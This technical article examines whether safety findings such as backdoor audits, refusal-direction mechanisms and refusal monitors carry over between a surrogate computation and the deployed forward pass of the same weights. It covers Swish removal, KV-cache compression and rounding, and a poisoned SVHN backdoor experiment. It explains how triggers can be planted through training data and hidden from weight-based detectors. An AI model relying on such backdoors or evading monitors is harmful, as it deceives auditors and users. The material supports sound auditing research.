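# Do Safety Findings Carry Over Between Different Forward Passes Through the Same Weights?

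## One set of weights, several computations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. For a given text, the model's weights and its forward pass determine those probabilities. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that the developer sets by training and stores in a file. The forward pass is the full procedure that combines the weights with an input to produce an output, including the number of layers it runs and the precision of its arithmetic.

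People commonly call the file of weights "the model". This usually causes no problems, because most people who load the file run much the same computation with it. But a company that serves a model to many users may round intermediate values to save memory, or stop the computation early to save time. A researcher who wants to understand the network may remove the steps that are hard to analyze algebraically and study the rest. In each case, the weights may be exactly the ones that passed a safety test, but the computation is different.

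A forward pass can be written as y = f(θ, x), where θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the output and f for the forward pass itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, follows the common practice of writing θ as a subscript of f, which makes the forward pass and the weights look like one object. Writing them separately makes it clear that a second forward pass, g, can use the same weights. Its output g(θ, x) can differ from f(θ, x) on any input, and nothing in θ alone rules this out.

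The deployed computation is the forward pass that processes users' requests. A surrogate is a computation that someone studies instead because it is easier to analyse. A finding transfers if someone established it on one of these computations and it is also true of the other.

### Inside one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of similar design. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, the documentation of a small model whose training outsiders can re-check step by step, write one layer as two lines:

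h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))

output = h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

x stands for the vectors that enter the layer, one per token. Both lines add to those vectors, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the sum into token probabilities.

Because every layer reads from the same stream and adds to it, an operator can skip layers or read out the answer early, and the model will still produce an output. This is easy to do in networks that apply one block of weights several times in a row, which Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) study in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. The developers of one such family, Ouro, trained it with four loops, but an operator can run it with two without changing any weights.

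RMSNorm, the normalization step, divides each vector by its typical size so that the numbers stay in a workable range. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their layer equations because, for a fixed input, it reduces to one scaling factor and a linear step that neighbouring weights can absorb. But the scaling factor differs from one input to the next, so a recipe that freezes it at a single value computes a different function.

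Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys of the tokens so far and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. The token then receives an average of the values, weighted by those shares. A researcher can replace softmax with something simpler, but an operator is more likely to alter the KV cache, where the server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while the model writes. This cache grows very large for long texts. Two papers cover ways of changing it that leave the weights unchanged. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, study what happens when a server rounds the cached numbers to a few bits each. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop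 but Classifiers Hold*, look at servers that discard about 70% of the cache.

The MLP is the part of the layer that works on each token separately, and in many current models it is a gated layer. The usual form is SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, set out beside several relatives:

SwiGLU: (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂

Bilinear: (xW ⊙ xV)W₂

The layer multiplies its input by two matrices, W and V, applies an activation function called Swish to one of the results, multiplies the two results entry by entry (⊙), and maps the product back with a third matrix, W₂. Swish(z) is z times a factor that runs from 0 for very negative z to 1 for very positive z. Removing Swish leaves the bilinear layer, which has the same three matrices and an output that ordinary linear algebra can fully describe.

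*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a recent model for users' own devices, describes a model with 52 layers, each with three gated-layer matrices of 6,656 by 19,968 entries. These matrices contain about 20.7 billion of the 25.16 billion weights in the stack. Deleting the activation function therefore changes how four-fifths of the stack's weights enter the computation, without changing the weights themselves.

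A layer with one input and one output shows the effect. Suppose W = 2, V = 3 and W₂ = 1. For an input of 1, the gated layer gives Swish(2) × 3, or about 5.3, and the bilinear version gives a fairly close 2 × 3 = 6. For an input of −1, the gated layer gives about 0.7, but the bilinear version gives (−2) × (−3) = 6 again because the minus signs cancel. Without added constants, a bilinear layer always has the same output for x and −x. So if the input were −1 when a certain phrase occurs in the text and 1 when it does not, the phrase would lower the gated layer's output from about 5.3 to 0.7 without changing the bilinear layer's output.

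Number precision is also part of the recipe. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Donaghy and colleagues explain that different chips add long sums in different orders, and so get slightly different results from identical weights. The differences are in the last digits, but they can occasionally determine which token is chosen. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) ran 19 open models in a common 16-bit format and found that the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of about 1.2% of steps. Strictly speaking, two data centres that load the same file may therefore be running different forward passes.

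### How much of the weights two computations share

The evidence comes from very different kinds of pairs of computations, and it bears more directly on the question when the two computations share more of the weights θ.

| Weights of the second computation | Ways to get there | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Activation function removed; cached keys and values rounded or dropped; fewer or more loops | Direct |
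| Altered | Weights rounded to fewer bits (quantization) or set to zero (pruning); a part removed and the remainder fine-tuned | Partly direct |
| New | Trained components in place of original ones; a separate "student" network trained to imitate the original (distillation) | By analogy |

The line between identical and altered weights is less sharp than the table suggests. Rounding every weight to the nearest permitted value is a fixed rule, so it can count as part of the recipe, since f(round(θ), x) is still a function of θ and x. Evidence about plain rounding is therefore close to direct. Other compression methods need sample text to decide which weights matter, and Felicio gave four of them 128 passages of 512 tokens each. These methods add some information that was never in θ, and fine-tuning adds much more. If a researcher removes the activation functions, trains the network further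 until it works again and then finds that the two versions agree, the agreement may come as much from the extra training as from the shared weights.

The same caution applies to results from networks that never had the removed part. Shazeer, and later Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained models with bilinear layers that performed well. This shows that such networks can learn well, but not that weights trained with Swish still work without it. Replacement models, in which researchers swap parts of a network for trained components that are easier to interpret, are a mixed case because the untouched parts still run on the original weights.

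The ordering concerns what we can learn from a comparison about changing f while θ stays fixed, not how similar the computations are. For example, a distilled student that shares no weights with its teacher may reproduce the teacher's answers better than the teacher's own weights do with the activation functions removed.

Hosted models do not fit neatly into any row. Outsiders who query one observe the deployed computation directly, but they rarely learn which weights the provider loaded or how it runs them. If the answers change from one month to the next, the provider may have changed the weights or how it runs them.

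### Four kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is a conclusion about harmful behaviour or its causes. Some findings are stronger claims than others.

An auditor is checking a language model for backdoors. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes these as specific phrases that degrade a model's performance or make it do things it should refuse to do. An attacker can plant one by publishing text that later ends up in the training data. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears. The auditor removes the activation functions from the model's gated layers, leaves the weights unchanged, analyses this simplified version thoroughly and finds no backdoor. Does that finding hold for the deployed model, which still has its activation functions?

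One of the auditor's findings may be about behaviour on tested inputs. For example, the nonlinearity-free version may have given harmless answers to 500 prompts. This is the most modest kind of finding and the easiest to carry over, because anyone with access can run the same 500 prompts on the deployed model and check the answers.

The claim that a model contains no backdoor covers every input, including those nobody tried. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or bound a model's bias, but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals a property throughout testing leaves the same record as a model without it. Inspecting the model's internals helps, but it cannot rule out every backdoor either. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning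 Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), work on backdoors that are undetectable in principle implies that no detector can be complete, and that a detector can only be judged against others on a given class of backdoors.

The auditor has therefore made two inferences: first that the surrogate has no backdoor, because the search found none, and then that the deployed model has none either. Barez and colleagues discuss the second inference with a similar example. They argue that researchers who find no deception circuit in a surrogate may conclude only that they did not find one there, since two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. In the one-number layer above, even a perfect search of the bilinear version would have missed the phrase, because the phrase has no effect in that version.

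If the auditor had found a suspicious phrase, they could have tested it by typing it into the deployed model, and a false alarm would have taken a few minutes to rule out. A search that finds nothing gives the auditor nothing to test on the deployed model. Surrogates are therefore much more useful for raising suspicions than for dismissing them.

Some methods examine the weights without running a forward pass. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a statistic computed from the weights alone, which identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. Such a result describes the weights, so it holds for every computation that uses them, but it doesn't show whether a given forward pass would act on the trigger. An attacker who trains against the statistic can also hide the trigger from the overall ranking.

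Another kind of finding describes an internal mechanism, that is, how a computation produces its behaviour. A much-studied example is the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which affects whether the model refuses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to sort claims about mechanisms by the evidence they need. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, that shows the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not yet that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism or will hold up against new attacks. A different forward pass is a change of conditions, so by their standard even a sound intervention result needs a fresh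 test there.

Findings about how well an intervention or a monitor works, such as "this filter catches the model's refusals", can fail to transfer even when the behaviour itself transfers. Chen and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, once with its full cache and once with 30% of it, and had two monitors score the same replies. A keyword filter put the refusal rate at 98.0% with the full cache and 80.5% with the reduced one, while a trained classifier put it at 99.0% and 99.5%. A human annotator read 56 replies on which the monitors disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53 of them. With the reduced cache, the model still refused most requests but no longer always used the stock phrases. Similarly, if the auditor tunes a backdoor scanner on the nonlinearity-free version, it might miss a backdoor in the deployed model because the scanner no longer fits, even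 if the backdoor behaves the same way in both.

### Measuring agreement

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate matches the deployed computation. A surrogate may give the same outputs (prediction), respond to the same parts of the input (attribution), or go through the same internal steps (mechanism). Nearly all the common measures concern outputs.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions in a text at which both computations rank the same token highest. Researchers usually give both computations the same text up to each position, so that one early difference does not make the later text diverge. Felicio's flip rate is the share of remaining positions, where the top token changes.

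KL divergence compares the whole list of probabilities. If p(v) is the probability that the deployed computation gives to token v, and q(v) the one that the surrogate gives, then at one position

KL = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)],

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the lists are identical. Researchers report its average over positions.

KL divergence and top-1 agreement can rank surrogates differently. If the deployed computation gives three tokens 48%, 42% and 10%, and the surrogate gives them 42%, 48% and 10%, KL is only 0.008, but the top token changes. If the deployed computation gives 90%, 5% and 5%, and the surrogate gives 70%, 15% and 15%, KL is about fourteen times larger, at 0.116, but the top token stays the same. Whether the top token flips depends on the margin between the two leading candidates. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of models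 with their originals and found that the number of flips relative to the square root of KL varied fourfold across models and texts. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities, tracked flips more closely. The flip rate was typically about 1.05 times the total variation.

Each of these figures is an average over chosen text. If the auditor's trigger phrase does not occur in that text, the version without nonlinearities can reach 100% top-1 agreement with the deployed model even if the deployed model has the backdoor.

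Perplexity measures how well a single model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the text's actual tokens, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) class perplexity and accuracy as capability metrics, as distinct from distance metrics, which compare two models. Gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others and leave perplexity unchanged. Dutta and colleagues found the same cancellation in accuracy, which often moved by 2% or less under compression while 5% or more of the answers changed from right to wrong or back. Xu and colleagues point out that refusal is a behaviour, not a likelihood, so a model can predict ordinary text very well and still comply with a request it would have refused at full precision.

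The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it depends on how replies are judged. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the choice of a keyword filter as judge was nearly enough on its own to create a 17-point drop. A high refusal rate on harmful requests can also mislead. When Azizi and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer, with a quarter of its layers, they scored 95.3% of its replies to harmful requests as refusals, but also 99.4% of its replies to harmless ones. The truncated model solved none of 120 maths problems. They therefore report a refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, which was −0.041 here. They also report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that receive real, on-topic help. Harmful compliance and the refusal rate on harmful requests need not add up to one, because a rambling reply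 neither refuses nor helps.

Comparing refusal rates shows only the net change. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, a change in the forward pass might make it comply with 30 of those 900 and refuse 30 of the 100 it used to answer. The refusal rate would still be 90%, but 60 decisions (6%) would have flipped. Xu and colleagues count only flips in the dangerous direction, as the share of original refusals that turn into compliance. In this example, that is 30 of 900, or 3.3%. Dutta and colleagues use "flip" for answers that change between right and wrong, and leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. A flip rate is hard to interpret or compare with others without knowing which changes it counts.

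## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

KL divergence, flip rates and refusal rates compare two computations on text that someone chose to run. A proof can also cover inputs that nobody has tried, including a backdoor's trigger phrase. Several simple proofs are relevant to surrogates, but each depends on conditions that usually fail when an activation function is deleted from a trained network.

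### One neuron with and without Swish

Let g be the input to the activation function of a single unit in a gated layer. The deployed unit computes swish(g) = g × sigmoid(g), where sigmoid(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g). The surrogate passes g on unchanged. Suppose the unit's other branch has the value 1, and the model refuses whenever its refusal score, 2 plus the unit's output, is above zero.

| g | Deployed output | Surrogate output | Deployed score | Surrogate score |
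|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 4 | 5.93 (refuses) | 6 (refuses) |
| −4 | −0.07 | −4 | 1.93 (refuses) | −2 (complies) |

The two outputs are within 2% of each other at g = 4, but they lead to opposite decisions at g = −4. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would report that the model complies with any request that pushes g below −2. The deployed model never complies with these requests, because Swish has a minimum of about −0.28, which keeps the deployed score above 1.7.

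This is a false alarm, but with different weights the same error hides a real problem. If the refusal score is −1 minus the unit's output, then at g = −4 the surrogate scores 3 and refuses, but the deployed model scores −0.93 and complies.

The difference between the two outputs is exactly g − swish(g) = −swish(−g). It never exceeds 0.28 when g is positive, but its magnitude grows almost as fast as that of g when g is negative. Normalization limits the length of the vector that enters the layer, so g has a lowest possible value, but in a wide layer that value is usually too far from zero to give a useful bound on the difference.

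The surrogate is also wrong for small g. Near zero,

swish(g) = g/2 + g²/4 − g⁴/48 + …

The leading term is g/2, but the surrogate outputs g, so removing Swish roughly doubles the output for small g. At g = 0.1, for example, the deployed unit gives 0.0525 and the surrogate gives 0.1. The error of a first-order approximation shrinks faster than the input. Here the error stays at about half the input however small the input gets, so plain removal is not a first-order approximation. Halving W₂ would fix the small values, but the output at g = 4 would then be 2 instead of 3.93. The doubling makes this layer's share of the residual stream too large, and RMSNorm can't correct this because it rescales the whole sum.

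In *CP-MLPs*, an algebraic study of gated layers, Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026) work out what else is lost when Swish is removed. Written as a polynomial in its input, a SwiGLU layer has terms of degree 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, while a bilinear layer has only degree 2. They also use the identity swish(g) − swish(−g) = g. Multiplying both sides by the other branch shows that the bilinear layer's output for x is exactly the sum of the gated layer's outputs for x and −x. In the earlier one-number layer, the gated outputs of 5.3 and 0.7 add up to the bilinear layer's 6. Removing Swish preserves the sum of the two outputs but loses their difference, and the trigger phrase in that example acted only through the difference.

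A researcher can do better than plain removal by approximating a layer with a polynomial. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that fits a layer, including a gated one, with the smallest average squared error when the layer's inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Belrose and Rigg tested the formulas on a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Gaussian distributions describe this dataset well, and the quadratic fits explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. A finding from the simplest fit, a linear one, also transferred to the original network. When they erased from the images the four directions that mattered most to the linear fit, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%.

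But a small average error allows large errors on rare inputs. If g follows a standard Gaussian, the best straight-line fit to Swish is about 0.21 + g/2. At g = −5, the line gives −2.29 and Swish gives −0.03, a difference large enough to flip the decision in the first example. A standard Gaussian yields a value below −5 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so such values hardly affect the fit, but an attacker could look for a prompt that produces one.

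### How much change a decision can absorb

When a change to the forward pass has only a small effect on the outputs, there is a simple guarantee. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. Suppose the operator always takes the token with the highest logit, which is known as greedy decoding, and that the change moves no logit by more than ε. The leading token can lose at most ε, and any rival can gain at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. If the gap was larger than 2ε, the leading token still wins:

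z₁ − z₂ > 2ε implies z₁ − ε > z₂ + ε.

A lead of 1 logit is therefore safe if ε is 0.4, but not necessarily if ε is 0.6.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares replies from the same models in two common 16-bit number formats and also gives the exact condition under which the chosen token changes. Ignoring ties, it changes if and only if another token's logit gains more on the top token's logit than it was originally behind. Raising every logit by 10, for example, leaves the choice unchanged. The 2ε rule is safe but conservative, because the largest changes usually affect tokens whose logits are too low for them to be chosen.

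Measurements of small numerical changes agree well with this account. Servers often process several requests together in a batch, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them among the 1,405 where the gap had been below 0.05. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in the small model TinyLlama, where 59 of 100 maths replies differed between formats. Of those 59, 30 had an exact tie at the first differing token, while the median gap in the replies that agreed was about 5.9.

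Coarser rounding can change a large share of tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a typical gap of only 1 to 3 logits in maths and code. In that setting, rounding the cached keys and values to 8 bits changed about 40% of tokens, and rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 42.8%. The proposed explanation is that both changes move the logits by more than the typical gap, and that beyond this point the flip rate depends on how many tokens have small gaps rather than on what moved the logits. This hypothesis rests on two similar numbers, but it is consistent with the margin condition.

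Using the condition requires knowing ε. Running both computations on an input and comparing the logits gives ε for that input, but it also shows directly whether the token changed. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε comes from an argument that covers inputs nobody has run. Such an argument exists for rounding because each operation has a known maximum error, which is about 0.4% of the value in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. However, a proof has to assume that all these errors push in the same direction through every layer, so the resulting ε tends to be very large. For the removal of Swish, there is no small maximum error to start from.

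Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to widen the gap between a model's top two tokens instead. They measured how much batching changed this gap, then fine-tuned small models to keep it at least twice as large as the 99.9th percentile of those changes. Flips fell by 35%, and the share of maths replies that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips occurred at the same gaps as before, so the training made small gaps rarer but did not eliminate them.

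Many services draw each token at random according to its probability instead of using greedy decoding. A similar bound holds for this kind of sampling. If no logit moves by more than ε, no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ε), or about 11% when ε = 0.05. Over a reply of 500 tokens, however, these factors multiply to e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound is too loose to be useful for the reply as a whole.

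### From one token to a whole reply

Small flip rates also add up under greedy decoding. If a change flips 0.1% of tokens, and each flip is independent of the others, about 39% of 500-token replies contain at least one flip (1 − 0.999^500). With the 0.19% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, the figure would be 61%. They cite earlier measurements of 0.3% to 1.3% on larger models, which would give 78% to more than 99%.

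Flips are not independent, because near-ties between candidate tokens are more common in some texts than in others. Without assuming independence, a flip rate of 0.1% per token implies only that 500-token replies average 0.5 flips. The share of replies with at least one flip could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every token flips in those replies and none flip in the rest, to 50%, if no reply has more than one flip.

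These calculations also assume that both computations keep receiving the same text. In actual use, each one continues from its own output, so a single differing token can change the rest of the reply. Du and colleagues found that 49% to 100% of replies differed between the two formats, depending on the model and the task. Outside the Qwen family, the first difference typically came after 34 to 50 tokens.

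Different text can still lead to the same decision. Only 41% of TinyLlama's maths replies were identical in the two formats, but 58% reached the same final number. With Qwen2.5-3B, only 26.2% of the programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same test result. On 100 maths problems, though, 19 of that model's answers changed between right and wrong, even though it got 27 right in one format and 28 in the other.

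None of these tasks involves refusal, where the timing of a flip probably matters a lot. A flip in the first few words of a reply could turn a refusal into compliance, while a flip in the 300th word of an explanation is unlikely to. No formula converts a token flip rate into a rate of flipped refusals, so researchers have to measure refusals directly.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the auditor compares the decisions of the surrogate and the deployed model on 3,000 prompts and finds no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates above one in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, but a rate just below that is still possible. On a service with 10 million daily requests, such a rate would mean nearly 10,000 disagreements a day.

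If n trials produce no failures, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials as the number needed to bound a rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The limit is much higher for small test sets. Xu and colleagues report flips separately for 21 privacy prompts. Even if none had flipped, the 95% interval they use would reach up to about 15%.

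In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to safety tests and finds that clean results can be strong evidence about common failures. On a 520-prompt benchmark, if an unsafe model has a failure rate of 1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. For a surrogate, a few hundred matching decisions are good evidence that disagreements aren't common, but weak evidence about rare ones.

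The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests is closer to running 30 independent tests than 3,000. Test conditions also matter. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, with 384-token texts and batches of 8 or 16, batching changed the gap between the top two tokens at about 54% of positions, but with 512-token texts it changed none at any batch size they tried. Someone who had tested only 512-token texts would have concluded that batching has no effect on this model.

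Adversaries create a bigger problem. Suppose two computations disagree on a fraction p of the test distribution, and no kind of prompt is more than K times as common in real use as in the test. The computations then disagree on at most a fraction K × p of prompts in real use. This bound is useful if real use differs only a little from the test. But an attacker who finds one prompt on which the computations disagree can send it every time, so K has no useful limit. Even if p is only 1/1,000, the bound reaches 100% once K is 1,000.

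Backdoors are an extreme case. If the trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random five-token string has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching it. The average disagreement would be practically zero, but whoever planted the trigger could produce a disagreement whenever they liked.

More prompts of the same kind would not help much. Kaur argues that the value of a test depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. In one illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the failure rate in question is one in 1,000. An auditor who wants to trust a surrogate should therefore search for inputs on which it differs from the deployed model, not only run more ordinary text.

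### Comparing bilinear networks on every input

Two networks made of bilinear layers and similar parts can be compared algebraically, without running either on any data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces tensor similarity, a score between −1 and 1 computed from the two networks' weights. People have successfully trained networks of this kind from scratch.

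The method starts from the fact that a bilinear layer is a polynomial. Each output is a sum of terms a_jk x_j x_k, where x_j and x_k are input entries and the coefficient a_jk is a sum, over the hidden units, of products of entries of W, V and W₂. Appending a constant 1 to the input adds linear and constant terms. A second bilinear layer gives products of four input entries, and a third gives products of eight. Attention is also a polynomial if the softmax is replaced by a product of two linear score patterns. The whole network is then one polynomial, completely described by the array of its coefficients, called a tensor.

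However, different coefficients can describe the same function. One layer may have a₁₂ = 3 and a₂₁ = 0, and another a₁₂ = 1 and a₂₁ = 2. Both compute 3x₁x₂, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. Symmetrization replaces a_jk and a_kj with their average, which is 1.5 in both layers. Arefin and colleagues prove that this does not change the function. Averaging removes a matrix S whose entries change sign when j and k swap. Swapping j and k throughout the sum of S_jk x_j x_k only relabels the terms, so the sum stays the same. But the swap also reverses the sum's sign, so the sum must be zero for every x. After symmetrization, each polynomial has exactly one array of coefficients.

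Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrays, treated as long vectors. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A cosine equals 1 only when two vectors point in the same direction. This gives the equivalence theorem, which states that **the similarity is 1 if and only if one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input**. A network with a backdoor computes a different polynomial from one without it, so their similarity is below 1.

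Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then adjust the way the cosine weighs the coefficients, so that it also reflects how much the outputs differ. They choose the weighting under which the product of two arrays equals the average product of the networks' outputs on standard Gaussian inputs. For one output of a single bilinear layer without constants, with symmetrized coefficients a_jk and b_jk, this Gaussian metric is

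E[f(x)g(x)] = 2 Σ a_jk b_jk + (Σ a_jj)(Σ b_jj).

Tensor similarity can detect differences that don't appear on ordinary data. For example, let f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃², and suppose that x₃ is zero in all ordinary data and large when a trigger is present. Then f and g are equal on ordinary data, but their tensor similarity is 1/√1.03, or about 0.985, because it is computed over Gaussian inputs, in which x₃ also varies.

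A score below 1 is harder to interpret. If the similarity is s, the best rescaling still leaves a share 1 − s² of the average squared output unexplained. For s = 0.99 that share is about 2%, and it is again an average. For a single bilinear layer, this average does limit the worst case. If two outputs have a root-mean-square difference of r, they differ by at most r|x|²/√2 on an input x of length |x|. For an input with 128 coordinates of ordinary size, that is about 90 times r, which still leaves an attacker plenty of room. General networks have no such limit.

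#### The house-number backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from Google Street View. Their model had one bilinear layer between two linear ones and no normalization. After ordinary training, they trained it further on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label "9". The model learned the backdoor and classified 96% of images with the diamond as nines. Its accuracy on clean images was still 85% in training and 81% in testing.

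They then compared saved copies of the model from before and after the poisoning. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups of copies from the average similarity within them. A higher number means the measure separates the groups more clearly.

| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
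| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Outputs on triggered images separate the groups best, but an auditor can only use them after finding the trigger. Of the measures that don't require this, tensor similarity did best, and it also pointed to the affected digit. All of these figures depend on having a copy of the model from before the attack, which an auditor who receives only the finished model lacks. A drop in similarity could also come from harmless training.

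Real inputs are not Gaussian either. In a toy task, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, apparently because many weights then had no effect on the answer. Activations in a language model may also leave many directions unused, in which case tensor similarity would count differences that never show up in practice.

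For deeper networks, the theorem still guarantees that functions with a score of 1 match up to scale, but a low score no longer means that they differ. This is because the full array of coefficients is too large to build, so the researchers process and symmetrize each layer separately. For example, one network could compute x₁x₂ and square it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and multiplies them. Both give x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0. The largest model in the experiments was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 2.9 million parameters.

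#### Why the theorem does not reach the deployed model

Tensor similarity compares two bilinear networks. It cannot compare a bilinear surrogate with a deployed model that uses softmax or SwiGLU, because the deployed model is not a polynomial and has no finite array of coefficients. Truncating the series for Swish does not solve this, because the series converges only for g between −π and π and diverges at 4 and −4, the values in the first example.

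Similarity between two surrogates also does not guarantee similarity between the original layers. Suppose the one-number layer has W = 2 and V = 3, and a second layer has W = −2 and V = −3. Without Swish, both compute 6x², so their tensor similarity is exactly 1. With Swish, an input of 1 gives about 5.3 in the first layer and 0.7 in the second. Flipping both signs does not change a bilinear layer's output but greatly changes a gated layer's. The same is true of symmetrization, which discards the information about which branch is the gate.

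If an auditor removes Swish from a trusted model and a suspicious one and finds a similarity of 1, the theorem guarantees that the versions without Swish match up to scale, but not that the deployed models do.

### Why one part of a network is not enough

Tensor similarity covers the whole network, but researchers often study one weight matrix or attention pattern at a time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that studying parts in isolation can mislead even when the forward pass stays the same.

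One theorem concerns pruning, which here means setting individual weights to zero. Given any small transformer with L layers, a much wider transformer with 4L layers and random weights can, with high probability, be pruned to compute almost the same function. As a corollary, for any two small transformers and any single weight matrix in the large network, the large network can be pruned to imitate either one, with that matrix identical in both pruned versions. If one small transformer refuses harmful requests and the other complies, an auditor who looks only at that matrix can't tell which one the pruned network imitates.

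The proof works because the pruned network needs only half of its layers for the imitation. The other half pass their input along nearly unchanged and can be at any depth, so the matrix someone inspects may belong to one of them. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that a milder version of the problem occurs in training. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not use the obvious solution, which is to attend to the last bracket that is still open. Across 40 random starting points, the attention patterns on one test string differed by 2.20 on average, on a scale where random patterns differ by 2.85. The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed what the first layer computes, so the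 variety depends on how tightly training is constrained. The paper also proves that even uniform attention, which gives every earlier token an equal share, is enough for the task on strings of any length, and models trained with it scored above 99%.

Matching predictions are therefore weak evidence for a claim about mechanism. Pruned surrogates need particular care, because their remaining weights may be identical to the deployed model's and still play a different role. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine components in isolation. Their result does not rule out methods that trace a computation through the whole network.

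## Experiments that remove nonlinearities and normalization

Experiments can show how much a trained network relies on its activation functions and normalization, which the proofs don't show. There are four main designs, and each removes or freezes one or both of these parts to make the forward pass easier to analyse.

| Design | What changes | What happens to the weights | Findings it could support |
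|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | Gated layers lose their activation function | Training from scratch, or fine-tuning | Mechanisms of the bilinear network |
| LayerNorm removal | Normalization divides by a constant | Fine-tuning | Behaviour on ordinary text, and ideas about mechanisms to test on the original |
| Detached Jacobian | Gates, attention shares and scaling factors keep the values they had on one prompt | Nothing | The mechanism behind one output |
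| Linear model of depth | A small linear system stands in for the layers near one prompt | Nothing | How well an intervention works |

None of the four could support a claim about every input, such as the absence of a backdoor.

### Deleting Swish from trained weights

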